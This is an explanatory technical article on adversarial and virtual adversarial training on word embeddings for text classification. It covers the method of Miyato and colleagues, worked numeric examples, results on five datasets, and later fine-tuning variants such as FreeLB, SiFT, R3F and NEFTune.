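# Adversarial and virtual adversarial training on word embeddings for text classification

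## Adversarial training and the difficulty of applying it to text

In adversarial training, a machine-learning model learns from inputs that the training procedure has altered slightly to make the model fail. Researchers developed the method for images. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied it to text by altering the vectors of numbers that represent words inside a neural network, rather than the words themselves. They posted their paper, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, in May 2016 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2017. They aimed to make text classifiers more accurate, including in the common case where only a small part of the available text is labelled.

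### From a film review to a probability

Text classification means assigning a document to one of a fixed set of classes. The paper's main test case is a collection of IMDB film reviews, each either positive or negative. One negative review begins, "A professional production with quality actors that simply never touched the heart". Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, list it among the reviews that a classifier based on short phrases gets wrong and a network that processes the whole sequence gets right. "Professional production" and "quality actors" sound like praise, but the verdict depends on the rest of the sentence.

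A network computes with numbers, so each word must be represented as numbers. The simplest representation is a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at that word's position and 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, "actors" becomes a single 1 and 49,999 zeros. This vector only identifies the word, so the network uses it to look up a second, much shorter vector, the word embedding, in a table with one row per word. In the IMDB models of Miyato and colleagues, an embedding has 256 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers along with all the others in the network. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*, the goal is for words with similar meaning and function to have similar embeddings.

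The embeddings then enter a long short-term memory network (LSTM) one at a time, in order. The LSTM keeps a record of the text so far and updates it with each new word. Learned "gates" control the update by deleting information that is no longer needed, adding information that may matter later, and selecting what is useful at the current word. Simpler recurrent networks tend to lose information from many words back, which would be a serious weakness here because the average IMDB review is about 240 words long. After the last word, a small additional layer turns the LSTM's final state into a probability for each label, such as 0.3 for positive and 0.7 for negative.

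Training compares these probabilities with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that is higher the less probability the network gave to that label. The gradient of the loss shows how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network were increased slightly. Training moves all of these numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The same calculation can also produce the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change the example to raise the loss. Adversarial training starts from this second gradient, which ordinary training of an image classifier doesn't use.

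A large network can overfit, meaning that its loss is close to zero on its training examples but it still does badly on new ones. A regularizer is an addition to training meant to reduce overfitting. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a widely used regularizer of the same name, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training so that they cannot depend too closely on one another. Text networks can require a lot of dropout. On IMDB, Dai and Le got good results by dropping 80% of the dimensions of the input embeddings.

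### Adversarial examples in images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest pixel changes that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The changes they found were hard or impossible to see. In one set of pictures, the network labeled every altered image "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly, but it misclassified every adversarial version, though these were far less distorted.

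They also added adversarial examples to the training data. A small network trained this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a conventional penalty on large weights and about 1.3% using carefully applied dropout. They called the evidence preliminary, and finding each adversarial example took a lot of computation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, removed most of the computation needed to generate adversarial examples. They argued that neural networks behave in a largely linear way, and that in a linear model many tiny changes add up if each pushes in the harmful direction. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so a barely perceptible shift in every one of them can swing the output. If that is right, one can skip the long search, compute the gradient of the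 loss with respect to the image once, and move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. At each training step, their procedure generates new adversarial versions of the current images using the network's current weights, keeps the original labels, and trains on the altered and unaltered images together.

Adversarial training improved both robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. On unaltered test digits, the error rate of a network that already used dropout fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network overfitted without adversarial training, with an error rate of 1.14%, but averaged 0.78% over five runs with it. These gains in accuracy are small in absolute terms, but error rates on MNIST were already too low for large ones.

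In later work on images, robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared image classifiers from a public ranking of robust models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. Across four benchmark settings, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture; with exact matches only, the range is 4 to 14 points. The robustness is also incomplete. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge networks still "nowhere near as robust as human vision" after a decade of work. Adversarial training therefore does not automatically improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the claim that it does so for text needs separate evidence.

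### Doing without labels

Goodfellow's procedure requires the correct label of every example, because it perturbs the input in the direction that raises the loss for that label. An unlabelled image has no such loss, so there is no gradient from which to find this direction.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, got round this by finding the small change to each input that would most alter the network's output probabilities. They measured the difference between the original and altered probabilities by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. Training then pushes the network to give the altered input the same probabilities as the original. Neither step uses the true label. In a fuller account, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explained that the method is called "virtual" because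 the network's current output serves as the label when the real one is missing. They argued that this output should be close to the truth when labelled examples are plentiful, which suggests that the method might go wrong when they are scarce.

Training a network to match its own predictions can help because unlabelled examples show where the inputs lie. In a two-dimensional toy problem from the 2017 paper, the classifier at first gave different labels to points in the same cluster. Its boundary ran through the middle of the data, where a small shift in the input changes the output a great deal and the penalty is therefore high. Moving the boundary into the empty space between the clusters lowers the penalty. A handful of labels can then be enough to identify each cluster's class.

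The tests in the 2015 paper were all on toy data and images. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and some 59,000 unlabelled ones, virtual adversarial training reached 2.33% error, against 21.98% for a plain network. On photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labels, the figures were 24.63% and 43.21%. A rival method, the ladder network, did better on MNIST, with 1.06%. The MNIST result is also somewhat less impressive than "100 labels" suggests, because the experimenters used a separate set of 1,000 labelled digits to choose their settings. But the method's independence from labels did not make it less accurate when the whole MNIST training set was labelled. Its error was then 0.64%, against 0.71% for the best version of adversarial training that the experimenters ran.

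### Why words do not admit small changes

Adversarial training assumes that an input can change slightly, as an image can. Digital images often store each pixel at one of 256 levels, and people do not notice a change of one level.

A word encoded as a one-hot vector cannot be changed slightly and remain a word. If the 1 for "never" in a review is lowered to 0.99 and the entry for "always" is raised from 0 to 0.01, the result is not a word and could not appear in any document. The smallest change that yields another word moves the whole 1 to a different position. This change has the same size whichever word is substituted, so "film" is as far from "movie" as it is from "toothbrush". Adversarial training also assumes that the change is too small to alter the right answer, so it keeps the original label on the altered example. This assumption can fail when even one word is replaced. If a review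 says the quality actors never touched the heart, changing "never" to "always" makes the original label wrong.

Miyato and colleagues solve this problem by perturbing the word embeddings, whose entries are real numbers and can change by any amount. The LSTM processes a perturbed embedding just as it would the original. However, a perturbed embedding matches no row of the embedding table, so the resulting input does not correspond to any real text. They therefore proposed the method only as a regularizer.

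### Unlabelled text and pre-training

Semi-supervised learning means learning from a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues considered text classification an ideal setting for it, because unlabelled text exists in such quantity. Somebody has to read a document to label it, whereas collecting one costs next to nothing. The proportions in their own datasets make the point:

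| Dataset | Task | Labelled training examples | Unlabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Elec | Amazon electronics reviews, positive or negative | 24,792 | 197,025 |
| RCV1 | Reuters news articles, 55 topics | 15,564 | 668,640 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Short snippets of film reviews, positive or negative | 9,596 | 7,911,684 (borrowed from Amazon film reviews) |
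| DBpedia | Wikipedia pages, 14 categories | 560,000 | none |

Adversarial training can draw only on the third column. Virtual adversarial training can draw on the third and the fourth.

The unlabelled text was also used for pre-training before any perturbation, following earlier work by Dai and Le. They had found LSTMs hard to train on long documents. With random initialization and careful tuning, an LSTM had 13.5% error on IMDB, and training broke down when they made the network larger. They therefore trained the LSTM first on a task that needs no labels, then used the resulting embeddings and weights as the starting point for classification.

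They tried two pre-training tasks. One was language modelling, in which the network predicts each next word of a text, so the text itself provides the correct answers. The other was a sequence autoencoder, which compresses a whole document into a single vector and then reproduces the document from it. Pre-training with the autoencoder reduced the IMDB error to 7.24%. For the language model, their results table gives 7.64% and their discussion 8.98%, but the improvement is large either way. Good embeddings alone did not explain the improvement, since an LSTM that started with ready-made embeddings and random weights elsewhere still had an error of 10%. More unlabelled text also helped. On Rotten Tomatoes, pre-training the autoencoder on millions of Amazon film reviews reduced the error from 20.3% to 16.7%.

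Miyato and colleagues adopted the language-model version and trained it on the labelled and unlabelled texts together. They applied it to both their baseline and their own methods, so any gain from perturbation is in addition to what the network had already learned from the unlabelled text.

Pre-training also affects what a perturbation means. In a new network the embeddings are random, so a step from one towards another has no meaning. After pre-training, words that appear in similar contexts have nearby embeddings. Miyato and colleagues say on their conference poster that pre-training is important to the method because a perturbation of such embeddings can be interpreted as a perturbation of "semantics". But these embeddings capture only a limited kind of semantics. A language model learns which words fit the same slots in a sentence, and "good" and "bad" fit nearly all the same ones, so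 their embeddings end up close together even though the network must next learn to tell good reviews from bad.

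## How the perturbations are computed and used in training

### Fixing the scale of the embeddings

Miyato and colleagues limit each perturbation r to a maximum length ε, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). But whether a perturbation of that length is small depends on the length of the embedding. With this limit alone, training could make the perturbations harmless without improving the classifier. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the weights that the LSTM applies to them by 100. The classifier's output on every ordinary text stays the same, but a perturbation of length ε has a hundredth of its former effect.

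Goodfellow and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in image networks when they perturbed hidden layers, the layers between input and output. If the values in those layers had no upper bound, training made them very large. Perturbing the pixels avoided this because pixels come from the data, so training cannot enlarge them. Embeddings are the input to the LSTM, but training sets their values, so they can grow.

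The remedy is to normalize the embeddings. Write vₖ for the embedding of the k-th word in the vocabulary and fⱼ for the frequency of the j-th word in the training texts. The network receives, in place of vₖ,

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

where E(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ vⱼ and Var(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ (vⱼ − E(v))².

Google's *research/adversarial_text/layers.py* (2017), part of the code released for the method, applies this formula to each embedding dimension separately. Each dimension then has mean 0 and variance 1 when words are weighted by how often they occur in the training texts. Multiplying the whole embedding table by 100 does not change the result, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

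Weighting by frequency matters because most words in a large vocabulary are rare. The released code's default vocabulary has 86,934 entries, and in an unweighted average a word that occurs twice would count as much as "the". With the weighting, normalization sets the scale of the typical word in a text, but a rare word adds so little to the variance that its embedding can still be unusually long.

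### The adversarial perturbation

The method concatenates the normalized embeddings of a text's words into one vector s. An IMDB review of average length has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, so its s has 61,184 entries. Let p(y | s; θ) be the probability that a network with parameters θ assigns to the label y. The worst perturbation for a labelled text is the vector r of length at most ε that minimizes log p(y | s + r; θ̂), where θ̂ is a copy of the current parameters held constant while r is computed.

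Nobody can find this r exactly for a neural network in reasonable time, so Miyato and colleagues use the linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images. Near s,

log p(y | s + r; θ̂) ≈ log p(y | s; θ̂) + g · r

where g is the gradient of log p(y | s; θ̂) with respect to s. Only the last term depends on r. Among all vectors of length at most ε, the one that points directly against g makes g · r smallest, so

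r = −ε g / ‖g‖.

One backward pass through the network gives g. Because ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, each entry moves in proportion to its gradient, and the words to which the prediction is most sensitive move furthest. The image version instead limits the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel moves by the same amount.

The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss on the perturbed texts with their original labels, averaged over the N labelled examples:

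L_adv(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | sₙ + rₙ; θ).

Training minimizes the sum of this and the ordinary loss on the unperturbed texts.

The perturbation r depends on the network's parameters through g, but the method treats r as a constant when it updates them. Differentiating through r as well would add a term to the gradient that accounts for how the perturbation changes with the parameters. In their 2015 paper on images, Miyato and colleagues tried including this term in virtual adversarial training and found it so volatile that they got no effective regularization from it. Dropping it improved accuracy on new examples and made the model smoother. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that adversarial perturbations they could differentiate through regularized much less well than their usual ones.

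### A two-number example

A very small classifier illustrates the sizes involved. Its input s has two entries, and it gives a positive label the probability σ(w · s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. In this example, w = (3, 4), s = (0.2, 0.1), the label is positive and ε = 0.1.

Then w · s = 1, so p = 0.731 and the loss, −log p, is 0.313. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)w, or about (0.807, 1.076), and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The perturbation is therefore r = (−0.06, −0.08). It moves the input to (0.14, 0.02), where w · s = 0.5. The probability falls to 0.622 and the loss rises to 0.474.

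The linear approximation predicts a rise of ε‖g‖ = 0.134, but the actual rise is 0.161 because the loss curves upward. The direction is still exactly right, because only w · s affects this classifier's output and no other step of length 0.1 lowers w · s as much. In a deep network, the direction is also approximate.

A step of the same length at right angles to w, such as (0.08, −0.06), leaves w · s at 1. In a space of many dimensions, random noise is mostly at nearly right angles to w, so it has little effect.

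### The virtual adversarial perturbation

Virtual adversarial training replaces log p(y | s), which needs a label, with the KL divergence between the outputs on the original and the perturbed text. From a distribution p to a distribution q, this divergence is

KL[p ‖ q] = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

with one term for each class. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the r, again of length at most ε, that makes KL[p(· | s; θ̂) ‖ p(· | s + r; θ̂)] as large as possible.

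The linear approximation fails here. At r = 0 the two distributions are equal, so the divergence is zero. Since the divergence is smooth and never negative, this is a minimum and the gradient there is zero, so it can't be used to choose a direction for r. The directions differ only in how fast the divergence grows as r moves away from zero, which depends on the curvature.

Miyato and colleagues gave the full derivation in their 2017 paper on images, and it carries over to text with s in place of the image. The first term of the approximation that does not vanish is the quadratic one:

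KL ≈ ½ rᵀ H r

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at r = 0. For a given length, this expression is largest when r lies along the dominant eigenvector of H. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, without turning it; the dominant one is the direction it stretches most. So the perturbation should be ε times the unit vector in that direction.

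Computing H is impractical. For the average IMDB review, H would have about 3.7 billion entries, and the time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the input's size. Two standard numerical methods, used together, avoid the need to compute H.

The power method finds the dominant eigenvector of H by starting from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replacing it with Hd, rescaled to unit length. A random d is a mixture of all the eigenvectors. Each multiplication stretches the dominant component more than the others, so d turns towards the dominant eigenvector unless it started exactly at right angles to it.

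The method approximates Hd with a finite difference, which avoids computing the Hessian H itself. H describes how the gradient changes from point to point, so for a tiny number ξ, Hd is roughly the gradient of the divergence at ξd minus the gradient at 0, divided by ξ. The gradient at 0 is zero, as before, and the division by ξ can be dropped because the method rescales the result anyway. This leaves only one gradient to compute, at a short random step away from the text. In the image experiments, ξ was one millionth.

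The text paper uses one round of this and writes d for the whole small step, so that

r = ε g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of KL[p(· | s; θ̂) ‖ p(· | s + d; θ̂)] with respect to s + d.

There is no minus sign this time, because the aim is to raise the divergence, whereas the adversarial version lowers a log-probability. The virtual adversarial loss is the average divergence over all N′ texts, labelled and unlabelled:

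L_v-adv(θ) = (1/N′) Σₙ KL[p(· | sₙ; θ̂) ‖ p(· | sₙ + rₙ; θ)].

Only the first distribution, the output on the original text, has the hat, which means it is held fixed. Each update therefore pulls the output on the perturbed text towards this fixed output, and never the reverse. Miyato and colleagues had found in 2015 that fixing the first distribution improved accuracy further.

### Why one step can be enough

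Running the power method for more than one round did not improve accuracy on images. With 4,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues inferred that one direction had far more curvature than the rest, but warned that this might not hold for other data and models.

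For a classifier with two classes there is a better reason. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives the same quadratic approximation and writes its matrix as

F = Σₖ p(k | s) ∇log p(k | s) ∇log p(k | s)ᵀ

which statisticians know as the Fisher information matrix. As *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) shows, it contains only as many gradients as there are classes, however long the input is. That work uses the fact to get the most sensitive direction of an image classifier from a small matrix with one row and one column per class.

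With two classes, as in IMDB, Elec and Rotten Tomatoes, the two gradients lie on a single line because the probabilities add up to 1. The curvature is then zero in every direction perpendicular to that line, and one round of the power method finds the line from almost any starting point. The news collection RCV1 has 55 topics, so its classifier can have up to 54 independent sensitive directions, and one round only approximates the most sensitive one. The quadratic formula is accurate only for small r, so the most sensitive direction close to the text may not be the worst one at the full distance ε.

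It also follows that, for a labelled review with two possible labels, the adversarial and virtual adversarial perturbations lie on practically the same line. They can differ in sign, as the two-number classifier shows. There the gradient of the divergence at s + d is

(σ(w · (s + d)) − σ(w · s)) w

which is zero at d = 0 and otherwise a multiple of w. If the random step d happens to raise w · s, the result is r = (0.06, 0.08). If d lowers it, the result is (−0.06, −0.08).

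| Perturbation | Probability of the correct label | Loss | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0 |
| (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.0263 |
| (0.06, 0.08) | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.0226 |
| (0.08, −0.06) | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0 |

An exact search would always choose (−0.06, −0.08), which moves the distribution slightly more. The quadratic approximation has the same value for both signs. For a classifier of this form, the 2015 paper gives it as ½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖w‖², which is 0.0246 here. So about half the time, virtual adversarial training perturbs this example in the direction that makes the correct label more probable and penalizes the network for that change too, whereas adversarial training always makes that label less probable here.

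The factor p(1 − p) also makes the penalty strongest for inputs near the boundary between the classes, which fits the behaviour on the toy clusters. The factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

### One training step

Google's *research/adversarial_text/graphs.py* (2017) contains the code that puts the pieces together. With both losses switched on, one step runs as follows.

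1. Normalize the embedding table, look up the words of a batch of labelled texts (64 of them on IMDB), and apply dropout to the embeddings. The code deletes the same dimensions from every word of a given text.
2. Run the network on the result and compute the ordinary classification loss.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the embeddings as they stand after dropout. Rescale it to length ε for each text. This is the adversarial perturbation, and from here on it counts as a constant.
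4. Add it to the embeddings, run the network again, and compute the adversarial loss with the original labels.
5. Take a separate batch of texts, for which no labels are necessary. Embed them in the same way and record the network's output probabilities. Add a small random vector d, compute the gradient of the KL divergence, and rescale it to length ε. Run the network on the texts with this perturbation added, and compute the virtual adversarial loss.
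6. Add up the losses, compute the gradient of the total with respect to the network's parameters, and update them.

Adversarial training alone skips step 5, and virtual adversarial training alone skips steps 3 and 4. The next training update computes new perturbations from scratch because the network has changed. After training, the classifier runs on unperturbed embeddings.

Miyato and colleagues generate the perturbation after dropout because that order performed best in their trials, and they give no other reason. Dropout therefore cannot delete part of the perturbation, which enters the LSTM with its full norm.

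Virtual adversarial training adds a moderate amount of computation. According to the 2017 paper, it needs three backward passes per update with one round of the power method, compared with one without it. One of the three finds r, one is for the virtual loss and one is for the ordinary loss.

### How large the perturbations are

Miyato and colleagues chose ε separately for each method and dataset, using labelled texts held back from training. The other quantity they tuned for each method was the dropout rate. They left the weight of the added loss at 1, which probably does little harm. When ε is small, the virtual adversarial penalty on a text is about ½ε²λ, where λ is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. Doubling ε therefore has about the same effect as quadrupling the weight, so tuning one of them should be enough.

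"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" reports that ε = 5 works very well for both methods on IMDB. This limit applies to the whole text, and the paper doesn't convert it into a change per word. If the perturbation were spread evenly over 239 words, each word's share would have length 5/√239, or about 0.32. A normalized embedding has 256 entries with variance 1, so its typical length before dropout is √256 = 16. The average word's embedding would therefore move by about 2% of its length.

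The perturbation is spread unevenly across words, because those with larger gradients move further. In the extreme case, a single word would take the whole perturbation of length 5, nearly a third of the length of its embedding, and the rest would not move. Words in the middle of very long reviews receive no perturbation, because Miyato and colleagues generated it only for up to 400 words from each end, and the longest IMDB review has 2,506.

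The size of a perturbation, even one as small as 2%, is a poor guide to whether it preserves meaning. People can check a perturbed image by looking at it. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, the ε that gave the best accuracy produced images "on the verge of total corruption", and larger values hurt performance by forcing the network to give consistent predictions on images that no longer looked natural. Nobody can check a perturbed review by reading it, so ε is chosen by accuracy alone.

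Because the limit covers the whole text, the same ε moves the words of a short text further. With ε = 5, each word of a 60-word review would move by about 0.65 on average, twice as far as in a 239-word review. Some later methods for large language models limit the perturbation of each token instead.

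## Whether the method improves accuracy, and whether random noise would do as well

### Results on five datasets

Miyato and colleagues tested both methods on all five datasets, starting from the pre-trained LSTM. The baseline used dropout on the embeddings and no perturbation. They roughly optimized the architecture, batch size and number of training steps for the baseline and used the same values for every other method, which if anything favours the baseline. Only the dropout rate and ε varied between methods. The table gives the percentage of test documents that each classifier got wrong.

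| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 | 5.94 |
| Elec | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 | 5.55 |
| RCV1 | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 | 7.15 |
| DBpedia | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – | 0.84 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 | 16.7 |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets, and virtual adversarial training on four. Virtual adversarial training removed a fifth of the baseline's errors on IMDB but only about a twentieth on RCV1. The improvement over earlier work is smaller. On IMDB, virtual adversarial training tied with a more complicated earlier system, with error rates of 5.91% and 5.94%, a difference of seven or eight reviews out of 25,000.

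None of these figures has an error bar. Miyato and colleagues repeated the experiment only on Rotten Tomatoes, over five random divisions into training and test sets, and even there they report one number per method without the spread. Part of the uncertainty can be calculated from the size of the test sets. With 25,000 reviews and an error rate near 6%, the standard error from sampling reviews is about 0.15 percentage points, so the IMDB gain of 1.48 points is too large to be explained by which reviews were in the test set. It is unknown how much the error rate would change if they trained the same classifier again from a different random start.

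Virtual adversarial training failed on Rotten Tomatoes even though this dataset has by far the most unlabelled text. Miyato and colleagues speculate that the labelled sentences were too few and too short, so the virtual adversarial loss on unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on the labels, and the network learned to resist perturbations at the expense of classifying correctly. Shortness is probably the larger factor, because RCV1 has only about 1.6 times as many labelled examples, divided among 55 topics, but at 153 words each they contain about twelve times as much text. The 16.6% result with both losses together also fits this explanation, since the adversarial loss gives the labels more weight.

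A small enough ε nearly removes the virtual loss, so a careful search over ε should have given a result close to the baseline's 17.9%. Either the search did not include values that small, or there were too few held-out sentences to show which value was best.

### How much of the gain comes from the direction

Perturbing the embeddings in any direction might help a classifier that overfits. To check this, Miyato and colleagues ran controls on IMDB that replaced the computed perturbation with Gaussian noise and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The error was 7.20% when noise replaced the adversarial perturbation, using labelled reviews only, and 6.78% when it replaced the virtual adversarial perturbation, using labelled and unlabelled reviews.

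Virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate by 1.48 points. Training the network to keep its output steady under random noise, with the unlabelled reviews included, accounts for 0.61 points (7.39% to 6.78%), and choosing the direction of the perturbation accounts for the other 0.87 (6.78% to 5.91%). The direction matters more for adversarial training, where noise lowered the error rate by 0.19 points and choosing the direction lowered it by a further 0.99. On DBpedia, where all the data is labelled, random noise gave an error rate of 0.85%, about halfway from the baseline to adversarial training.

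The gap between adversarial perturbations and random noise depends on how large the noise was. Random noise is mostly at right angles to the gradient, so it is bound to be weaker than an adversarial perturbation of the same length, and a fair comparison would let it be longer. Miyato and colleagues describe the noise only as having a "scaled norm" and do not say whether they tuned its size separately. If they did not, longer noise might have closed some of the gap.

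### Overfitting and the embeddings of "good" and "bad"

In the IMDB learning curves, adversarial and virtual adversarial training both reached a lower test loss than the baseline. Later in training, the baseline and adversarial training began to overfit, while virtual adversarial training, which also uses the unlabelled reviews, kept its loss low. Adversarial training's loss on perturbed test reviews also rose again, a sign of overfitting, because it had been trained to resist perturbations only on the 25,000 labelled reviews.

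Miyato and colleagues also examined the embeddings. Pre-training had left "good" and "bad" close together. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was still the 3rd-nearest neighbour of "good", and with random noise it was the 6th. After adversarial training it was the 19th, and after virtual adversarial training the 21st. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from 4th to 36th with either method. They argue that when the two words are close, a small perturbation can invert the meaning of a review, and that training against such perturbations forces the words apart.

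The noise control makes this more convincing, because a classifier trained on randomly perturbed embeddings did not separate the words nearly as well. But the experimenters picked the words, and there were only a handful. They conclude that the method improves the quality of the embeddings, and for judging reviews it plausibly does. They did not test whether the new embeddings would be better for another task.

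### Later results on IMDB

Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019) lowered the IMDB error to 4.32% in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*. The best previous figure in their comparison was 4.60%, from ULMFiT, which is also built on a pre-trained language model. They kept both of Miyato's losses and added a third, entropy minimization, which rewards the classifier for confident predictions on all texts.

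Their work also shows how much a baseline can vary. Their bidirectional LSTM had 6.43% error on IMDB without perturbation or language-model pre-training, using only word2vec embeddings they had trained beforehand and a careful training recipe. This closes most of the gap between Miyato's baseline and adversarial results. On Elec, however, the recipe did worse than Miyato's baseline, with 7.40% error against 6.24%. Besides perturbation, entropy minimization contributed to the drop from 6.43% to 4.32%, and the unlabelled data may have too. For IMDB, that data included the test reviews without their labels.

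Sachan and colleagues also didn't normalize the embeddings, because doing so reduced accuracy in their first experiments. Normalization may have slightly hurt Miyato's baseline too, which had 7.39% error on IMDB with it and 7.33% without.

### Several steps instead of one

By then the field was moving from LSTMs to transformers, networks that process all the words of a text in parallel and use all of them to compute each word's representation. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers pre-trained on large amounts of text. Developers adapt them to a task by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on that task's labelled examples.

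Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, brought adversarial training to this stage. Their method replaces the single step with K smaller ones. It starts from a random perturbation δ₀ and repeats

δₜ = Π(δₜ₋₁ + α g / ‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, α is the step size, and Π shortens the result to length ε if it has become longer. The backward pass that produces g can produce the gradient for the network's parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB saves that gradient at every step and updates the parameters once, at the end, with the average. The network therefore trains on K versions of each text for the price of finding one strong perturbation. The first of these versions contains only the random δ₀, so with three steps, a third of the training signal comes from plain noise.

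On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's score, with an ensemble of seven models per task, rose from 88.5 to 88.8. The development-set results are more informative because Zhu and colleagues ran each setting five times and report medians. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the score rose from 67.6 to 71.1, with a standard deviation of about one point between runs. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 88.1%. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 training examples, accuracy was 90.6%, against a published 90.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. One would expect this much smaller gain from a regularizer, which helps less when labelled data are plentiful.

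Computing the perturbation in several steps is not clearly better than computing it in one. In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a transformer for biomedical text, with Miyato's one-step method, FreeLB and two other multi-step methods. The one-step method improved the score by between 0.3 and 0.9 points on five of six datasets. On the sixth, about relations between chemicals and proteins, the gain was 2 or 3 points, depending on which of the paper's two tables one uses. No method was consistently best. Perturbing a random half of the batches worked about as well as perturbing all of them.

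FreeLB does not normalize the embeddings, but He, Liu and colleagues (2020) returned to normalizing them in *DeBERTa*. Miyato and colleagues had done it to stop training from inflating the embeddings. He and colleagues did it because they observed that embedding lengths vary between words and between models, and vary more in models with billions of parameters, which made adversarial training unstable. Their version of virtual adversarial training, SiFT (scale-invariant fine-tuning), normalizes each word embedding and then perturbs it. They report that normalization substantially improved the fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones. But they used SiFT only on their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only for one benchmark, and they left a fuller study for later. Normalization slightly hurt a small LSTM but helped a large transformer, and no experiment has isolated why.

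### The case for random noise

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, argued that the search for a direction was unnecessary. They started from SMART, a fine-tuning method that, like virtual adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that most changes the output and penalizes the change. Their own method, R3F, drops the search. It minimizes

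L(θ) + λ (KL[p ‖ q] + KL[q ‖ p])

where L is the ordinary loss, p is the output on the original text, q is the output after the addition of random noise to the embeddings, and λ is a weight. Apart from the second KL term, this is close to the control that lost to virtual adversarial training in 2016.

Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, so ordinary fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per update, R3F takes 4, and FreeLB or SMART takes 6 or more. They report that R3F matches or exceeds both adversarial methods on GLUE. On CoLA, for example, the best of ten R3F runs scored 71.2, against a published 71.1 for FreeLB. This comparison is biased toward R3F, because the FreeLB figure is a median of five runs and R3F's own median was 70.6. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so R3F did about as well as FreeLB on this task, with less computation.

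Noise may do so well here, after doing worse on IMDB, because the aim here is to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. Aghajanyan and colleagues think that fine-tuning damages a model's general-purpose features and that penalizing changes in output protects them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one GLUE task, froze it, and trained only a single linear layer on top for each of six others. Models fine-tuned with R3F or its close variant R4F did best, followed by SMART and then ordinary fine-tuning. The LSTM classifier used on IMDB had to stop treating "good" and "bad" as near-synonyms, and random noise was poor at separating them.

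It is also unclear what the noise in R3F does, since its standard deviation is only 0.00001 per entry. Aghajanyan and colleagues used dropout as well, and they do not say whether the two passes through the network drop the same units. If the units differ, dropout probably changes the output far more than the noise does, and the penalty would act mainly on the differences caused by dropout.

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) simplified the recipe again, for training language models to follow instructions. It adds uniform random noise to the embeddings and trains on the noisy text with the ordinary loss. It has no KL term or second pass, so it adds almost no computation. It uses FreeLB's scaling, which keeps the overall magnitude of the noise about the same for short and long texts.

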